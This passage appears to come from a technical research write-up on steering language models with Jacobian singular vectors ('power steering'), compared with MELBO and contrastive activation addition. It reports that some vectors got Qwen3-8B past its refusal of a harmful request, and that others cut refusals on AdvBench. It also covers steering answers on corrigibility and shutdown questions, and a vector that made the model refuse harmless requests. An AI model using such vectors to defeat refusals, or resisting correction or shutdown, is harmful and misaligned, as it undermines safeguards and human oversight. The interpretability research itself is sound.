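This reading fits the description best, but the published code does not confirm it because the code handles only one prompt. The easiest way to extend the code to several prompts is to sum the products $J_i^{\mathsf T}J_iv$. This would be stacking, though an author might loosely call it a sum over Jacobians too. The code also reads all target positions, so literally summing the Jacobians of prompts with different lengths would need an extra step to give the matrices the same shape.

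The distinction could matter for these prompts, which are multiple-choice questions about whether a model accepts correction or shutdown. If the compliant answer is A in half of them and B in the other half, a direction that makes the model more compliant would push towards A in some prompts and towards B in others. If the target layer already represents the chosen letter, these effects partly cancel in the average, which would favour directions that always push towards the same letter. The stack would keep both kinds of direction. If the target layer still represents compliance, the effects agree across prompts and the average keeps the compliance direction too. Computing both sets of vectors from the same 32 prompts and comparing the subspaces would show how much the choice matters.

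## Steering language models with the recovered vectors

A right singular vector $v_i$ is a direction of unit length. To use it as a steering vector, one chooses a sign and a step size $\alpha$ and adds $+\alpha v_i$ or $-\alpha v_i$ at the source layer while the model generates text:

```python
step = sign * alpha * V[:, i]
source.register_forward_hook(lambda mod, inp, out: out + step)
model.generate(prompt)
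```

The hook adds the same vector at every token, including those the model generates. The Jacobian covered only the prompt, so the direction may have less effect later in the answer. The singular value measures how far the target activations move, but finding out whether and how the model's behaviour changed requires reading its steered output.

One possible target is the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. *an exploration of the j lens* uses them, so its leading right singular vectors are the unit directions with the largest effect on those scores. Ayyub instead uses a layer before the end, as MELBO does. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* justifies this choice by suggesting that middle layers may hold something like a plan for the answer, which the last layers turn into particular words, so a large change in the plan is more interesting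 than one in the wording.

### Choosing the step size

Ayyub first used $\alpha = 10$ for every vector. In Qwen3-8B, that is 0.7 to 2 times the length of the MLP outputs in early layers, but only 0.01 to 0.1 times their length in late layers. Vectors from early layers produced incoherent text, and vectors from late layers had little effect. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream at the source layer made the results more consistent.

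A relative step makes sense because each block of Qwen3 rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so the block responds mainly to the input's direction. If $v_i$ is at right angles to the activation, a step of 0.35 times the activation's length turns the activation by about 19 degrees at any layer. A fixed step of 10 would turn an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees and one of length 500 by about 1 degree.

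The factor 0.35 came from trial and error. MELBO also needs a hand-chosen vector size, and *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that for most prompts, an intermediate range of sizes gave varied but fluent text. The concern beforehand had been that small vectors would do nothing and large ones would produce only gibberish.

### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts from a known behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual version, which uses multiple-choice questions. For each question $x_i$, one answer $y_i^+$ matches the behaviour and another answer $y_i^-$ does not. The program runs the model on the question with each answer appended, records the activations $a$ at the chosen layer and averages the differences:

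$$v_{\text{CAA}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big].$$

This method takes two forward passes per question and no derivatives, but it requires labelled questions, so it cannot find a behaviour that nobody thought to ask about.

CAA measures how activations differ between two kinds of text, while the Jacobian measures how later layers respond to a change in activations, so the two can give different steering vectors. For example, if the activations differ by $(5, 1)$ between matching and non-matching answers, and the later layers have the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\, 3)$, the CAA vector lies mostly along the first coordinate, to which the later layers hardly respond. The leading singular vector lies along the second coordinate, but it would do so even if that coordinate had nothing to do with the behaviour.

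### MELBO and its small-step limit

MELBO searches for a perturbation $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ that changes the target layer as much as possible. For prompts $i$ and token positions $t$, its objective is

$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R}\;\sum_i\Big(\sum_t\|F_{i,t}(\theta) - F_{i,t}(0)\|^p\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Raising $p$ from its default of 2 to 4 concentrates the change on fewer positions. With a single prompt, $q$ doesn't affect which $\theta$ is best. An optimiser runs gradient ascent on this objective from a random start and can keep each new vector orthogonal to the earlier ones.

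For one prompt and $p = 2$, we write $\theta = Rv$ with $\|v\| = 1$ and expand the change at the target:

$$F(Rv) - F(0) = R\,Jv + \tfrac12R^2 c(v) + O(R^3), \qquad c_k(v) = v^{\mathsf T}\nabla^2F_k\,v.$$

The squared length, divided by $R^2$, is then

$$\frac{\|F(Rv) - F(0)\|^2}{R^2} = \|Jv\|^2 + R\,(Jv)\cdot c(v) + O(R^2).$$

As $R$ goes to zero, only $\|Jv\|^2$ remains. Its maximum over unit vectors is $\sigma_1^2$, reached at $\pm v_1$. If $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2$, the best directions for small $R$ approach $\pm v_1$. Requiring each further vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones gives $v_2$, $v_3$ and so on in the same limit.

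The term proportional to $R$ changes sign when $v$ does, so at larger steps curvature affects which of $v_1$ and $-v_1$ changes the output more. In the two-by-two example $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1x_2,\; x_1^2)$ at $(2, 3)$, steps of length 0.1 along $v_1$ and $-v_1$ change the output by 0.524 and 0.507, while steps of length 1 change it by 6.04 and 4.31. MELBO would find $v_1$ automatically, whereas the Jacobian gives no reason to prefer it to $-v_1$.

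The match with singular vectors depends on $p = 2$. With $p = 4$, the limiting objective is $\sum_t\|J_tv\|^4$, which generally has a different maximiser. With several prompts, $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the limiting objective is $\sum_i\|J_iv\|^2$, the squared norm of the previous section's stacked Jacobian applied to $v$. If Ayyub's multi-prompt vectors do come from the sum of the Jacobians, they are not the small-step limit of this version of MELBO.

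The two methods also find several vectors in different ways. When $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2$, $\|Jv\|^2$ has local maxima on the unit sphere only at $\pm v_1$, so power iteration converges to one of these from almost any start. At larger steps, MELBO's objective can have many local maxima, and different starts can lead to vectors that produce different behaviours.

Before Ayyub, MELBO's developer tried the small-step limit on a request that Qwen-1.8B refuses. Steering with the first few eigenvectors of the objective's Hessian at $\theta = 0$, which are the $v_i$ when $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, had no interesting effect at any vector size. This was an informal test of one prompt on a small model, but it means that Ayyub's positive results were not guaranteed.

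### The layer-pair map of Qwen3-8B

Ayyub's half-hour map of Qwen3-8B, published in March 2026, has 12 vectors for each layer pair. If it covered all 630 pairs, it contained 7,560 vectors, too many to judge by reading generated text. Ayyub therefore measured how much each vector changed the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. The model generated text only for layer pairs in which at least one vector's KL divergence exceeded 0.5.

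For small steps, the KL divergence has a simple form. Let $z$ be the logits, $J_z$ their Jacobian with respect to $\delta$, and $p$ the vector of next-token probabilities without steering. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,v^{\mathsf T}J_z^{\mathsf T}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T}\big)J_z\,v.$$

The formula weights logit changes by token probabilities, while $\sigma_i$ measures unweighted changes at the target layer. A vector can therefore rank low by singular value and high by KL divergence. Ayyub observed this and found the KL map more useful than a map of the top singular values.

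If only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and steering changes the difference between their logits by a small amount $\Delta$, the formula reduces to $\tfrac12p(1-p)\Delta^2$. The same $\Delta$ gives a value about 25 times as large when the tokens are equally likely as when one has 99% of the probability. The filter therefore favours prompts on which the model is already undecided about its next token.

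A high KL divergence often did not mean that the answer had changed much. Ayyub found that some high-scoring vectors changed only the formatting, or inserted one odd token before a nearly normal answer. The threshold of 0.5 partly explains this. If the unsteered model gives one token a probability of 1 and the divergence is measured from its distribution, a divergence of 0.5 leaves that token with a probability of $e^{-0.5} \approx 61\%$, so it is still the most likely token. The filter can also miss a change that only appears later in the answer, because it measures the divergence at only one position.

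Vectors from source layers in the middle of the network had the most consistent effects, while those from the final third had weaker ones. Steering with vectors from very early layers could produce a high KL divergence simply because the text became incoherent. The project's dashboard has results at the corrected step size for two prompts and at the original fixed step for seven, so comparisons between layers are more trustworthy for the two with the corrected step size.

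For one harmful request that Qwen3-8B normally refuses, the top vector from any one of source layers 5, 7, 11, 13, 14 and 16 could make the model comply. Several vectors from the same layer pair could each do so alone, although they are at right angles to one another. For a given source layer, the top vector hardly changed with the target layer, but vectors from different source layers pointed in different directions. Ayyub concludes that, for this prompt, the choice between refusing and complying dominates the Jacobian at many depths and is represented differently at each depth.

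Steering had a much weaker effect on code and storytelling, mostly changing the format or style. In one exception, a low-ranked vector made the model refuse a harmless creative-writing request. The vector caused a refusal only some of the time, but Ayyub could reproduce the effect on similar requests. Nothing in the request called for a refusal, so the vector did more than change the outcome of a close decision. However, Ayyub notes that refusal may be such a common direction in the model's activations that it shows up easily in the Jacobian, whatever the prompt.

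### Corrigibility in Qwen3-14B

Ayyub compared the methods on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction and shutdown by people. Ayyub tested each method on 60 questions from each of two multiple-choice datasets published by Anthropic, one about corrigibility and one about survival instinct. A typical question asks whether the model consents to being replaced by an updated version.

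| Method | Questions used to make the vectors | Layers | Vectors made | Vector chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 150, from both datasets | 22 | 1 | the only one |
| MELBO | 1, about corrigibility | 7 to 32 | 12 | number 5 |
| Power steering | 1, about corrigibility | 7 to 32 | 12 | number 9 |
| Multi-prompt power steering | 32, from both datasets | 7 to 32 | 12 | number 3 |

To choose the vectors, Ayyub looked at the difference between the logits of the two answers on the evaluation questions. He preferred vectors that shifted this difference a lot and in proportion to the step size. The model then answered the questions in text, with step sizes from −25 to 25.

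Power steering did about as well as MELBO, and both moved the answers more than CAA did. All the methods worked better on the corrigibility questions than on the survival instinct questions, and using 32 questions from both datasets did not fix this gap. Even the best vectors shifted the median answer but left the model favoring the wrong option on many questions.

CAA had one clear advantage, in that the model still chose one of the two answers at every step size. With large steps along the MELBO and power-steering vectors, it increasingly gave answers that matched neither choice, usually more often in one direction than the other.

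Unclear answers can distort the comparison if the corrigible share is calculated from clear answers only. Suppose the model gives 30 corrigible and 30 non-corrigible answers, and steering makes 20 of the non-corrigible ones unclear. The corrigible share rises from 50% to 75%, although no answer has switched from non-corrigible to corrigible. Counting such switches separately would avoid the problem.

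Choosing the best of 12 vectors also inflates the result, particularly if the same questions are used to select and evaluate the vector. Suppose the model's answers were unrelated to corrigibility under all 12 vectors. With 60 questions, each score would vary around 50% with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and the best of the 12 would reach about 60% on average. Selection gives MELBO and power steering an advantage over CAA's single vector but affects both equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either one's lead over CAA.

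Ayyub balanced the questions so that the corrigible answer was A as often as B. A vector that only pushed the model towards the letter A would therefore gain nothing on average. However, the datasets were probably in Qwen3's training data, as Ayyub acknowledges, and this may make the model easier to steer on these questions.

Ayyub also reports that cosine similarities between the MELBO and power-steering vectors were much higher than chance. In 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of 0.014, and the largest among 144 pairs (12 vectors from each method) would be about 0.04. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be far above chance, even though the vectors would be 78 degrees apart. As with two runs of power iteration, the cosines between the two 12-dimensional subspaces would be a better measure.

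A vector from one question can work on 120 others only if the model responds to that direction similarly on all of them. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. In Gemma-2-2B, layer Jacobians from randomly sampled prompts each had a few dominant singular values, which is direct evidence of dominant directions in a language model. The curves of singular values were also very similar. But similar singular values do not guarantee similar singular vectors, and the paper measures alignment between left singular vectors, while steering uses the right ones.

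### The seven-evaluation version

Ayyub and Strand repeated the comparison on Qwen3-14B with seven of Anthropic's evaluations of risks from advanced AI. They measured steering from the logits of the first answer token and from sampled answers judged by another language model. MELBO and power steering both beat CAA, including when a vector made for one evaluation was used on another.

Power steering and MELBO had similar logit results, but MELBO did modestly better on sampled text. This may be because MELBO searches for vectors at the step size used for steering, so it can account for curvature that the Jacobian leaves out. Small differences also build up over a long answer, as each token influences the next.

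The extra work MELBO requires may be worthwhile for one well-chosen layer pair, but it grows with the number of pairs, while power steering takes only about 15 batched passes per pair. Ayyub and Strand used power steering to map every layer pair from a single harmful request. Some of the resulting vectors also reduced refusals beyond the original prompt, in some but not all categories of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests.

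### Arithmetic in a base model

Ayyub tested steering on arithmetic problems with checkable answers, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has had no instruction training. Each problem, such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?", followed an example in which the answer came immediately after the question. Without steering, the model usually copied that pattern and guessed, and it answered about 6% correctly. Ayyub searched 378 layer pairs and found a vector, from source layer 7 and target layer 25, that raised accuracy to 90%. With this vector, the model worked out $a$ and $b$ before multiplying them.

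The write-up labels this vector "v1" and calls it the first singular vector, but it also lists a "v0" for the same layers. The numbering appears to start at zero, which would make the successful vector $v_2$ in the notation used here. Ayyub describes $v_1$ from the same source layer as a "bad" vector, so the direction with the largest response was not the one that helped.

Ayyub then tested this vector and one from layers 9 and 18 on other problems:

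| Task | Layers 7 to 25 | Layers 9 to 18 | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original problem | 80.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Two-digit addition | 71.2% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Three variables | 85.0% | 90.0% | 6.2% |
| Chained operations | 83.8% | 90.0% | 11.2% |
| Easy word problems | 94.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Hard word problems | 68.0% | 54.0% | 79.0% |

Accuracy on problems similar to the original was 80%, compared with 90% in the search. Some decline is normal when the best result from a large search is tested again, but the improvement over 7.5% is far too large to result from selection.

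On hard word problems, accuracy fell from 79% to 68% with one vector and to 54% with the other. The percentages are whole numbers, so the test probably used about 100 problems. If so, the first drop is a little under two standard errors and the second is nearly four, so the harm from the second vector is much more certain. Ayyub suggests that the step size, which was tuned on the variable problems, may have been wrong for word problems.

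The model could already multiply two numbers with 97.5% accuracy, so its arithmetic ability did not come from the vectors. Ayyub suggests that the vectors may just help it handle the variable format. Their effect was also somewhat fragile. Always choosing the most likely token, rather than sampling at a temperature of 0.7, sometimes restored the model's usual behaviour.

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports a similar earlier result for MELBO on Qwen-1.8B-Base. Seven of 32 vectors trained on one problem led the model to reason in steps, and one raised accuracy on other problems from 11% to 63%. The two experiments used different models and step sizes, so the higher figure for the singular vector doesn't show that power steering is the better method.

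*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that a small vector can have a large effect on a base model. Its steering vectors, trained with reinforcement learning, recovered a large part of the improvement from fine-tuning the full model on reasoning. The vector at the last layer acted mostly on the first generated token. Ayyub's vector enters much earlier, but a changed first token could explain some of its effect too, because a model that begins with "a=" has already started working out the values. Forcing the unsteered model to begin with "a=" would show how much the vector adds beyond that opening.

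Ayyub tested whether the direction occurs naturally by projecting the unsteered activations at the last token onto it. The projection was 3.68 times as large as onto random directions for the original kind of problem, and 0.60 times as large for non-mathematical word problems. This fits the idea that steering amplifies something the model already computes. The vector from layers 9 and 18 fits that idea less well, because it helped with arithmetic just as much, but its projection was largest on the non-mathematical problems, at 5.37 times the projection onto random directions.

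### Random directions and other controls

The most useful missing control is steering with random vectors. Ayyub uses random directions to put the projections in context but does not report steering with them, so we can't tell from the map how often an arbitrary vector of the same length would change an answer. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* gives only an impression from experiments that random vectors as long as the trained ones usually led to rewording or no change.

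Random vectors should go through the same selection as the singular vectors. For each layer pair, that means drawing 12 of them, applying the same step size and KL threshold, and keeping the best. This would show how much of the result comes from searching through thousands of candidates.

Comparing singular vectors with random vectors of equal length favours the singular vectors, because they are chosen for their large response. If five singular values are 10 and the other 5,115 are 1, a random unit vector produces a typical response of 1.05. A stricter test would lengthen the random vector until it changes the target activations as much as $v_1$ does. If only $v_1$ then changed the behaviour, the direction would matter and not just the size of the change in activations. The longer random vector might make the text incoherent, which would also be useful to know.

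*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives another reason for such controls. It studies losses that reward a particular first token, such as one that signals a refusal or a positive tone. The curvature of these losses with respect to the steering vector depended mainly on the Jacobian of the later layers and much less on which behaviour was rewarded. A sensitive direction may therefore affect many behaviours, so a change in corrigibility along $v_1$ does not show that $v_1$ is specific to corrigibility. Testing each vector on unrelated tasks, as Ayyub did with word problems, helps check whether it has other effects.

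Many different vectors can also steer a model toward the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, which builds on MELBO, describes more than 800 mutually orthogonal directions in one model that produce similar behaviour. This result makes it less surprising that several singular vectors from one layer pair can stop a refusal. They may be a few of many directions that would work, and finding them does not show that the model uses any of them to decide whether to refuse.

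The map probably omits some effective vectors because only one sign of each was tested. Testing both would double the number of steered runs but require no extra computation to find the vectors, since $-v_i$ is obtained by negating $v_i$. It would also double the number of candidates, so any random control would need both signs too.

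## Limits of a local and orthogonal description

The singular vectors of $J$ describe infinitely small steps, but Ayyub steered Qwen3-8B with steps about a third as long as the activations. The singular vectors are also at right angles to one another, while a model's features, the directions that represent properties such as "this request is harmful", may overlap.

### How large a step the Jacobian can predict

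As in the comparison with MELBO, a step of length $\alpha$ along a unit vector $v$ changes the target by $\alpha Jv + \tfrac12\alpha^2c(v)$ plus higher-order terms, where $c(v)$ contains the second derivatives of $F$ along $v$. The relative error of the prediction $\alpha Jv$ is

$$e(\alpha) = \frac{\|F(\alpha v) - F(0) - \alpha Jv\|}{\alpha\|Jv\|} \approx \frac{\alpha\,\|c(v)\|}{2\,\|Jv\|},$$

which reaches a tolerance $\tau$ at a step of about $2\tau\|Jv\|/\|c(v)\|$. Measuring the error takes one JVP and one forward run per step size:

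```python
leaf = delta                                  # F was computed from this
with torch.no_grad():
    for a in (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10):
        delta = a * v                         # the source hook adds this
        model(prompt)
        err = (saved["F"] - F - a * jv).norm() / (a * jv.norm())
        print(a, err.item())
delta = leaf
```

In the two-by-two example $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1x_2,\; x_1^2)$ at $(2, 3)$, the relative error along $v_1$ is $0.187\,\alpha$, so it reaches 10% at a step of 0.53. At a step of 1, the actual change is 17% larger than predicted, but its direction is off by only about 4 degrees. Errors in size and direction are worth recording separately, because a vector that moves the target in the right direction by the wrong amount may only need a different step size.

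Running both signs separates the curvature without any derivatives:

$$\tfrac12\big[F(\alpha v) + F(-\alpha v)\big] - F(0) = \tfrac12\alpha^2c(v) + O(\alpha^4).$$

Testing both signs of a steering vector already produces these runs. If the left-hand side is small compared with $\alpha\|Jv\|$, the two signs still produce nearly opposite changes at the target.

*Deep Causal Transcoding* (Mack, 2024) chooses a step size based on where the linear approximation breaks down. The method draws random unit directions, computes $Jv$ for each and finds the step $R$ at which the summed squared error of the linear prediction equals a constant. Mack wants the curvature to matter at this step because he expects meaningful computation to be nonlinear. The same constant, 0.5, worked for several models of about 7 billion parameters when source and target were ten layers apart. For a version of Mistral-7B trained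 to resist harmful requests, however, the resulting step was too small to steer the model, and Mack multiplied it by four. The summed error also depends on the number of directions drawn and the scale of the target activations, so 0.5 is not a universal threshold. Because the procedure uses random directions, it does not measure the linear range of $v_1$.

### Normalisation, gates and attention

Up to constants and learned weights, the rescaling at the start of each Qwen3 block turns its input $h$ into $h/\|h\|$. If $v$ is at right angles to $h$ and the step is $r\|h\|$, the true and predicted results are

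$$\frac{\hat h + rv}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat h + rv, \qquad \hat h = \frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

The true result always has length 1, while the predicted result gets longer as $r$ grows. The error is 5% of the predicted change at $r = 0.1$, 17% at $r = 0.35$ and 41% at $r = 1$. Ayyub's step of 0.35 times the length of the residual stream can therefore cause a 17% error in the first normalisation it reaches.

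*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) uses normalisation to bound the response of all the later blocks together. If steering starts from the residual stream $h$, the final stream is

$$h + \alpha v + G(\alpha),$$

where $G(\alpha)$ is the sum of what the later blocks add. Every block works on a normalised input, so the entries of $G(\alpha)$ stay below a fixed bound however large $\alpha$ becomes. The linear prediction for the change in $G$ has no such bound and must eventually overshoot. At very large $\alpha$, the term $\alpha v$ dominates the stream, and after the final normalisation the model's scores hardly depend on the prompt. This is one way in which an oversized step can produce incoherent text.

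The feed-forward part of these models adds curvature of its own. It multiplies two functions of its input, $\phi(W_gh)\odot(W_uh)$, before a final matrix. The first-order formula in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) changes one factor at a time. For a step $\delta$, it leaves out the term in which both change,

$$\phi'(W_gh)\odot(W_g\delta)\odot(W_u\delta),$$

as well as the term from $\phi''$. Both grow with the square of the step, and the paper recommends small interventions for this reason.

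In attention, the Jacobian can overestimate or underestimate the effect of a large step. Suppose attention chooses between two tokens and gives the first a weight of 0.5. The derivative predicts that raising that token's score by 4 will raise its weight by 1, but the weight cannot exceed 1 and rises by only 0.48. If the weight starts at 0.01 and the score rises by 5, the derivative predicts an increase of 0.05, while the actual increase is 0.59. A direction that makes the model attend to a token it previously ignored can therefore rank low in $J$ and still have a large effect at steering strength.

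Some evidence suggests that the linear range is wide enough in practice. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the nonlinear error negligible for steering strengths up to 3, because supposedly equivalent vectors kept having equivalent effects. This tests linearity less directly than comparing $F(\alpha v) - F(0)$ with $\alpha Jv$. A strength of 3 is also a larger change relative to the activations in some models than in others, since activation norms vary widely.

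*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* compares single-layer Jacobians across related prompts, such as prompts about dogs. If a layer were linear, its Jacobians would be identical across prompts. The measured Jacobians had an alignment of about 0.8 in early and late layers and less in between, so a layer's Jacobian is partly reusable across nearby activations. A Jacobian spanning 25 layers is harder to reuse because the error from each layer carries into the next.

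### An exact linear map that is not the derivative

Claims that language models are "locally linear" can refer to something other than $J$. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden treats three quantities as constants during differentiation: the divisor in each normalisation, the nonlinear factor in each activation function and the attention weights. The result is a "detached" Jacobian $J^+$, with one block for each input token. Multiplying the blocks by the input embeddings $x_i$ and adding the results gives the model's output embedding,

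$$y = \sum_i J_i^+x_i,$$

with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit precision. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output in this way.

The Swish function, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, shows the difference. At $x = 1$, the sigmoid is 0.731, and treating it as a constant gives a detached slope of 0.731. Multiplying this slope by the input reproduces the output exactly. The true derivative is 0.928, because the sigmoid also changes with $x$. When $x$ moves from 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094. The derivative gives an estimate of 0.093 for this rise, and the detached slope gives 0.073.

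Normalisation widens the gap. Doubling $h$ leaves $h/\|h\|$ unchanged, so the derivative along $h$ is zero. But if the divisor is held constant, the predicted output doubles. Golden states that the reconstruction holds only at the input where $J^+$ was computed, not nearby, so the accuracy of the reconstruction gives no reason to trust $J$ for larger steps.

The leading singular vectors of $J^+$ can still help show how the model produced its output. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden decoded right singular vectors into words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and left singular vectors into candidate next words such as "most". But power iteration on a model with these terms detached would not find the directions of greatest sensitivity. A finite-difference check would detect the mismatch, but the adjoint check would still pass because both products would use $J^+$.

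### What happened to the leading direction in recursive Sudoku models

Krishna and colleagues tested what happens after a step along $v_1$. They studied Tiny Recursive Models, networks of 5 to 7 million parameters that solve a Sudoku by repeatedly applying the same function to an internal state. The source is the state at one step, and the target is the state at the next. Each state has 99,328 numbers, so the full Jacobian would have nearly 10 billion entries and take up 39 GB.

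They ran ten rounds of power iteration on $J^{\mathsf T}J$, with forward-mode JVPs instead of double backward, in 32-bit precision and with unfused attention. Across 1,100 calculations, 98.6% met their tolerance for the change in $\sigma_1$. In separate runs, they moved the state along the computed $v_1$ by $10^{-4}$ of its length. The median ratio of the observed growth to the estimated $\sigma_1$ was 1.00. This is good evidence that the products were correct and the step was small enough for the linear approximation to hold, but not that the vector had converged, because $\|Jv\|$ predicts the growth along any unit vector $v$.

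The table gives medians. Those for $\sigma_1$ and growth include only puzzles that the model had already solved. The study used two separately trained attention models and one model in which a feed-forward network (MLP) replaces attention. Growth is relative to the size of the initial perturbation. The last column is the squared cosine between $u_1$ at one step and $v_1$ at the next, over both solved and unsolved puzzles.

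| Model | $\sigma_1$ | Along $v_1$, after 1 step | Along $v_1$, after 16 steps | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention A | about 27 | 24.4 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| Attention B | 18 to 19 | 21.1 | 0.096 | 0.00014 |
| MLP | 6.4 to 6.7 | 6.6 | 1.91 | 0.0018 |

In both attention models, a perturbation that grew more than twentyfold in one step had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size after 16. The last column suggests why. The output of the strongest amplification is almost at right angles to the direction that the next step amplifies most. An extreme case is

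$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 27 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest singular value of $J$ is 27, but applying $J$ twice reduces every perturbation to zero. The Sudoku models have a similar structure, with $v_1$ almost entirely in one half of the state and $u_1$ mostly in the other. Krishna and colleagues did not test whether the mechanism is the same.

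The perturbations lasted longer in the MLP model, but the evidence for lasting growth is weak. The 95% interval for the factor of 1.91 runs from 0.87 to 2.74, and 42% of the perturbations were smaller after 16 steps than at the start. The median was 0.91 for puzzles solved within the usual 16 steps and 3.10 for those solved later. A longer run would show whether the remaining perturbations die out.

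These results concern distance through the computation more than the size of the initial step. To find the direction with the greatest effect 16 steps later, one would apply power iteration to the Jacobian of all 16 steps together,

$$J_{t+15}\cdots J_{t+1}J_t,$$

whose leading vector need not resemble that of $J_t$. The same applies to a language model: a singular vector computed from layer 7 to layer 8 may say little about layer 32.

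The size limit also applied on unsolved puzzles. In the MLP model, perturbations in every tested direction, including random ones, grew about 4,000-fold in 16 steps, from $10^{-4}$ of the state's length to about 40% of it. Perturbations that large cannot keep growing at the same rate. A perturbation that is tiny at the source can therefore leave the linear range before it reaches a distant target.

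### Recomputing the direction along the way

Ramesh and colleagues handled curvature by taking many small steps. At each new point in an image generator's input space, they recomputed $J^{\mathsf T}J$, took its $k$th eigenvector and chose the sign that aligned it best with the previous direction, so that the path did not turn back. In a bedroom generator, following $v_1$ this way changed the camera angle smoothly while preserving the room's contents.

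Local changes along a singular vector usually affected only one or two attributes, but those attributes could vary along the path and between starting points. In a generator of simple shapes, following $v_1$ first shrank a square, then turned it into a heart, enlarged it and began to rotate it. In a generator of faces, $v_1$ changed gender, hair length, hair colour or the direction the face was turned, depending on the starting point.

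The same procedure could be applied to a language model. Instead of adding $\alpha v_1$ at once, a program could take ten steps of $\alpha/10$, recomputing $v_1$ at the current $\delta$ after each one. The sum of the steps would still be a single steering vector. However, this would require ten calculations instead of one, and the method could no longer reuse a single graph, which gives it most of its computational advantage over MELBO.

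### Two overlapping features

Smaller steps do not help with orthogonality. Suppose a model reads two features along the unit directions

$$p_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad p_2 = (\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}),$$

which are 60 degrees apart, and writes their effects along perpendicular unit directions $q_1$ and $q_2$ at the target. Then

$$J = q_1p_1^{\mathsf T} + q_2p_2^{\mathsf T}, \qquad J^{\mathsf T}J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.433 \\ 0.433 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

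The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The leading vector $v_1$ points along $p_1 + p_2$, halfway between the features, and $v_2$ points along $p_1 - p_2$. Neither vector isolates a feature, since a unit step along $v_1$ raises both features by 0.87, and a unit step along $v_2$ raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5.

If the first feature has three times the effect of the second, $v_1$ comes within 3 degrees of $p_1$, but $v_2$ must be perpendicular to $v_1$ and ends up 33 degrees from $p_2$. The singular vectors can therefore match a dominant feature closely while matching weaker ones poorly. Features also mix when their target directions overlap. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are perpendicular and of equal strength, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are 60 degrees apart, the singular vectors are again the sum and the difference.

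The feature form and the singular value decomposition are two ways of writing the same matrix, and the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either, so a better algorithm for decomposing $J$ would not solve the problem. Mack argues from this ambiguity that a decomposition of the Jacobian is guaranteed to recover the true features only if they have distinct strengths and are exactly orthogonal at both source and target. Such a decomposition also cannot return more than $d$ directions, while under some theories language models use many more features than they have dimensions.

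Higher derivatives can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the second-order response in the example is

$$q_1(p_1\cdot\delta)^2 + q_2(p_2\cdot\delta)^2.$$

The Hessian of this response along the target direction $y_1q_1 + y_2q_2$ is $2y_1p_1p_1^{\mathsf T} + 2y_2p_2p_2^{\mathsf T}$. It has rank one only when $y_1$ or $y_2$ is zero, and then it gives $p_1$ or $p_2$ directly, even if the features overlap.

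Larger steps carry similar information. If each feature takes effect only when its $p\cdot\delta$ exceeds 0.6, a unit step along $p_1$ triggers the first feature alone, since $p_2\cdot p_1 = 0.5$. A unit step along $v_1$ triggers both features, but would trigger neither if the threshold were 0.9. The Jacobian at $\delta = 0$ contains no information about either threshold.

Whether two directions are orthogonal also depends on the coordinates. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* points out that replacing activations $h$ by $Ah$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and adjusting the next layer's weights to match leaves every later activation the same. The Jacobian becomes $JA^{-1}$, and its singular vectors are generally not the old ones transformed by $A$. If the rows of $A$ are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the decomposition separates the two features perfectly, provided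 their strengths differ. A transformer's residual stream does not allow every such change, because normalisation depends on the Euclidean length of $h$. This makes its coordinates less arbitrary, but there is still no reason to expect features to be orthogonal in them.

### Linear and exponential transcoders

A deep causal transcoder, the method in *Deep Causal Transcoding*, approximates a stretch of a language model by a network with one hidden layer:

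$$\Delta(\theta) \approx \sum_\ell a_\ell\,\phi(p_\ell\cdot\theta)\,q_\ell.$$

Here $\theta$ is the steering vector and $\Delta(\theta)$ is the change at the target, averaged over token positions and prompts. Mack tried three choices of $\phi$. A linear $\phi$ gives the singular value decomposition of the averaged Jacobian, and a quadratic $\phi$ decomposes the second derivatives. An exponential $\phi$ uses derivatives of all orders, but there is no proof that its training algorithm recovers the true features.

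That algorithm closely resembles block power iteration. Each round makes the $p_\ell$ orthonormal and then updates

$$q_\ell \leftarrow \Delta(Rp_\ell), \qquad p_\ell \leftarrow J(Rp_\ell)^{\mathsf T}q_\ell,$$

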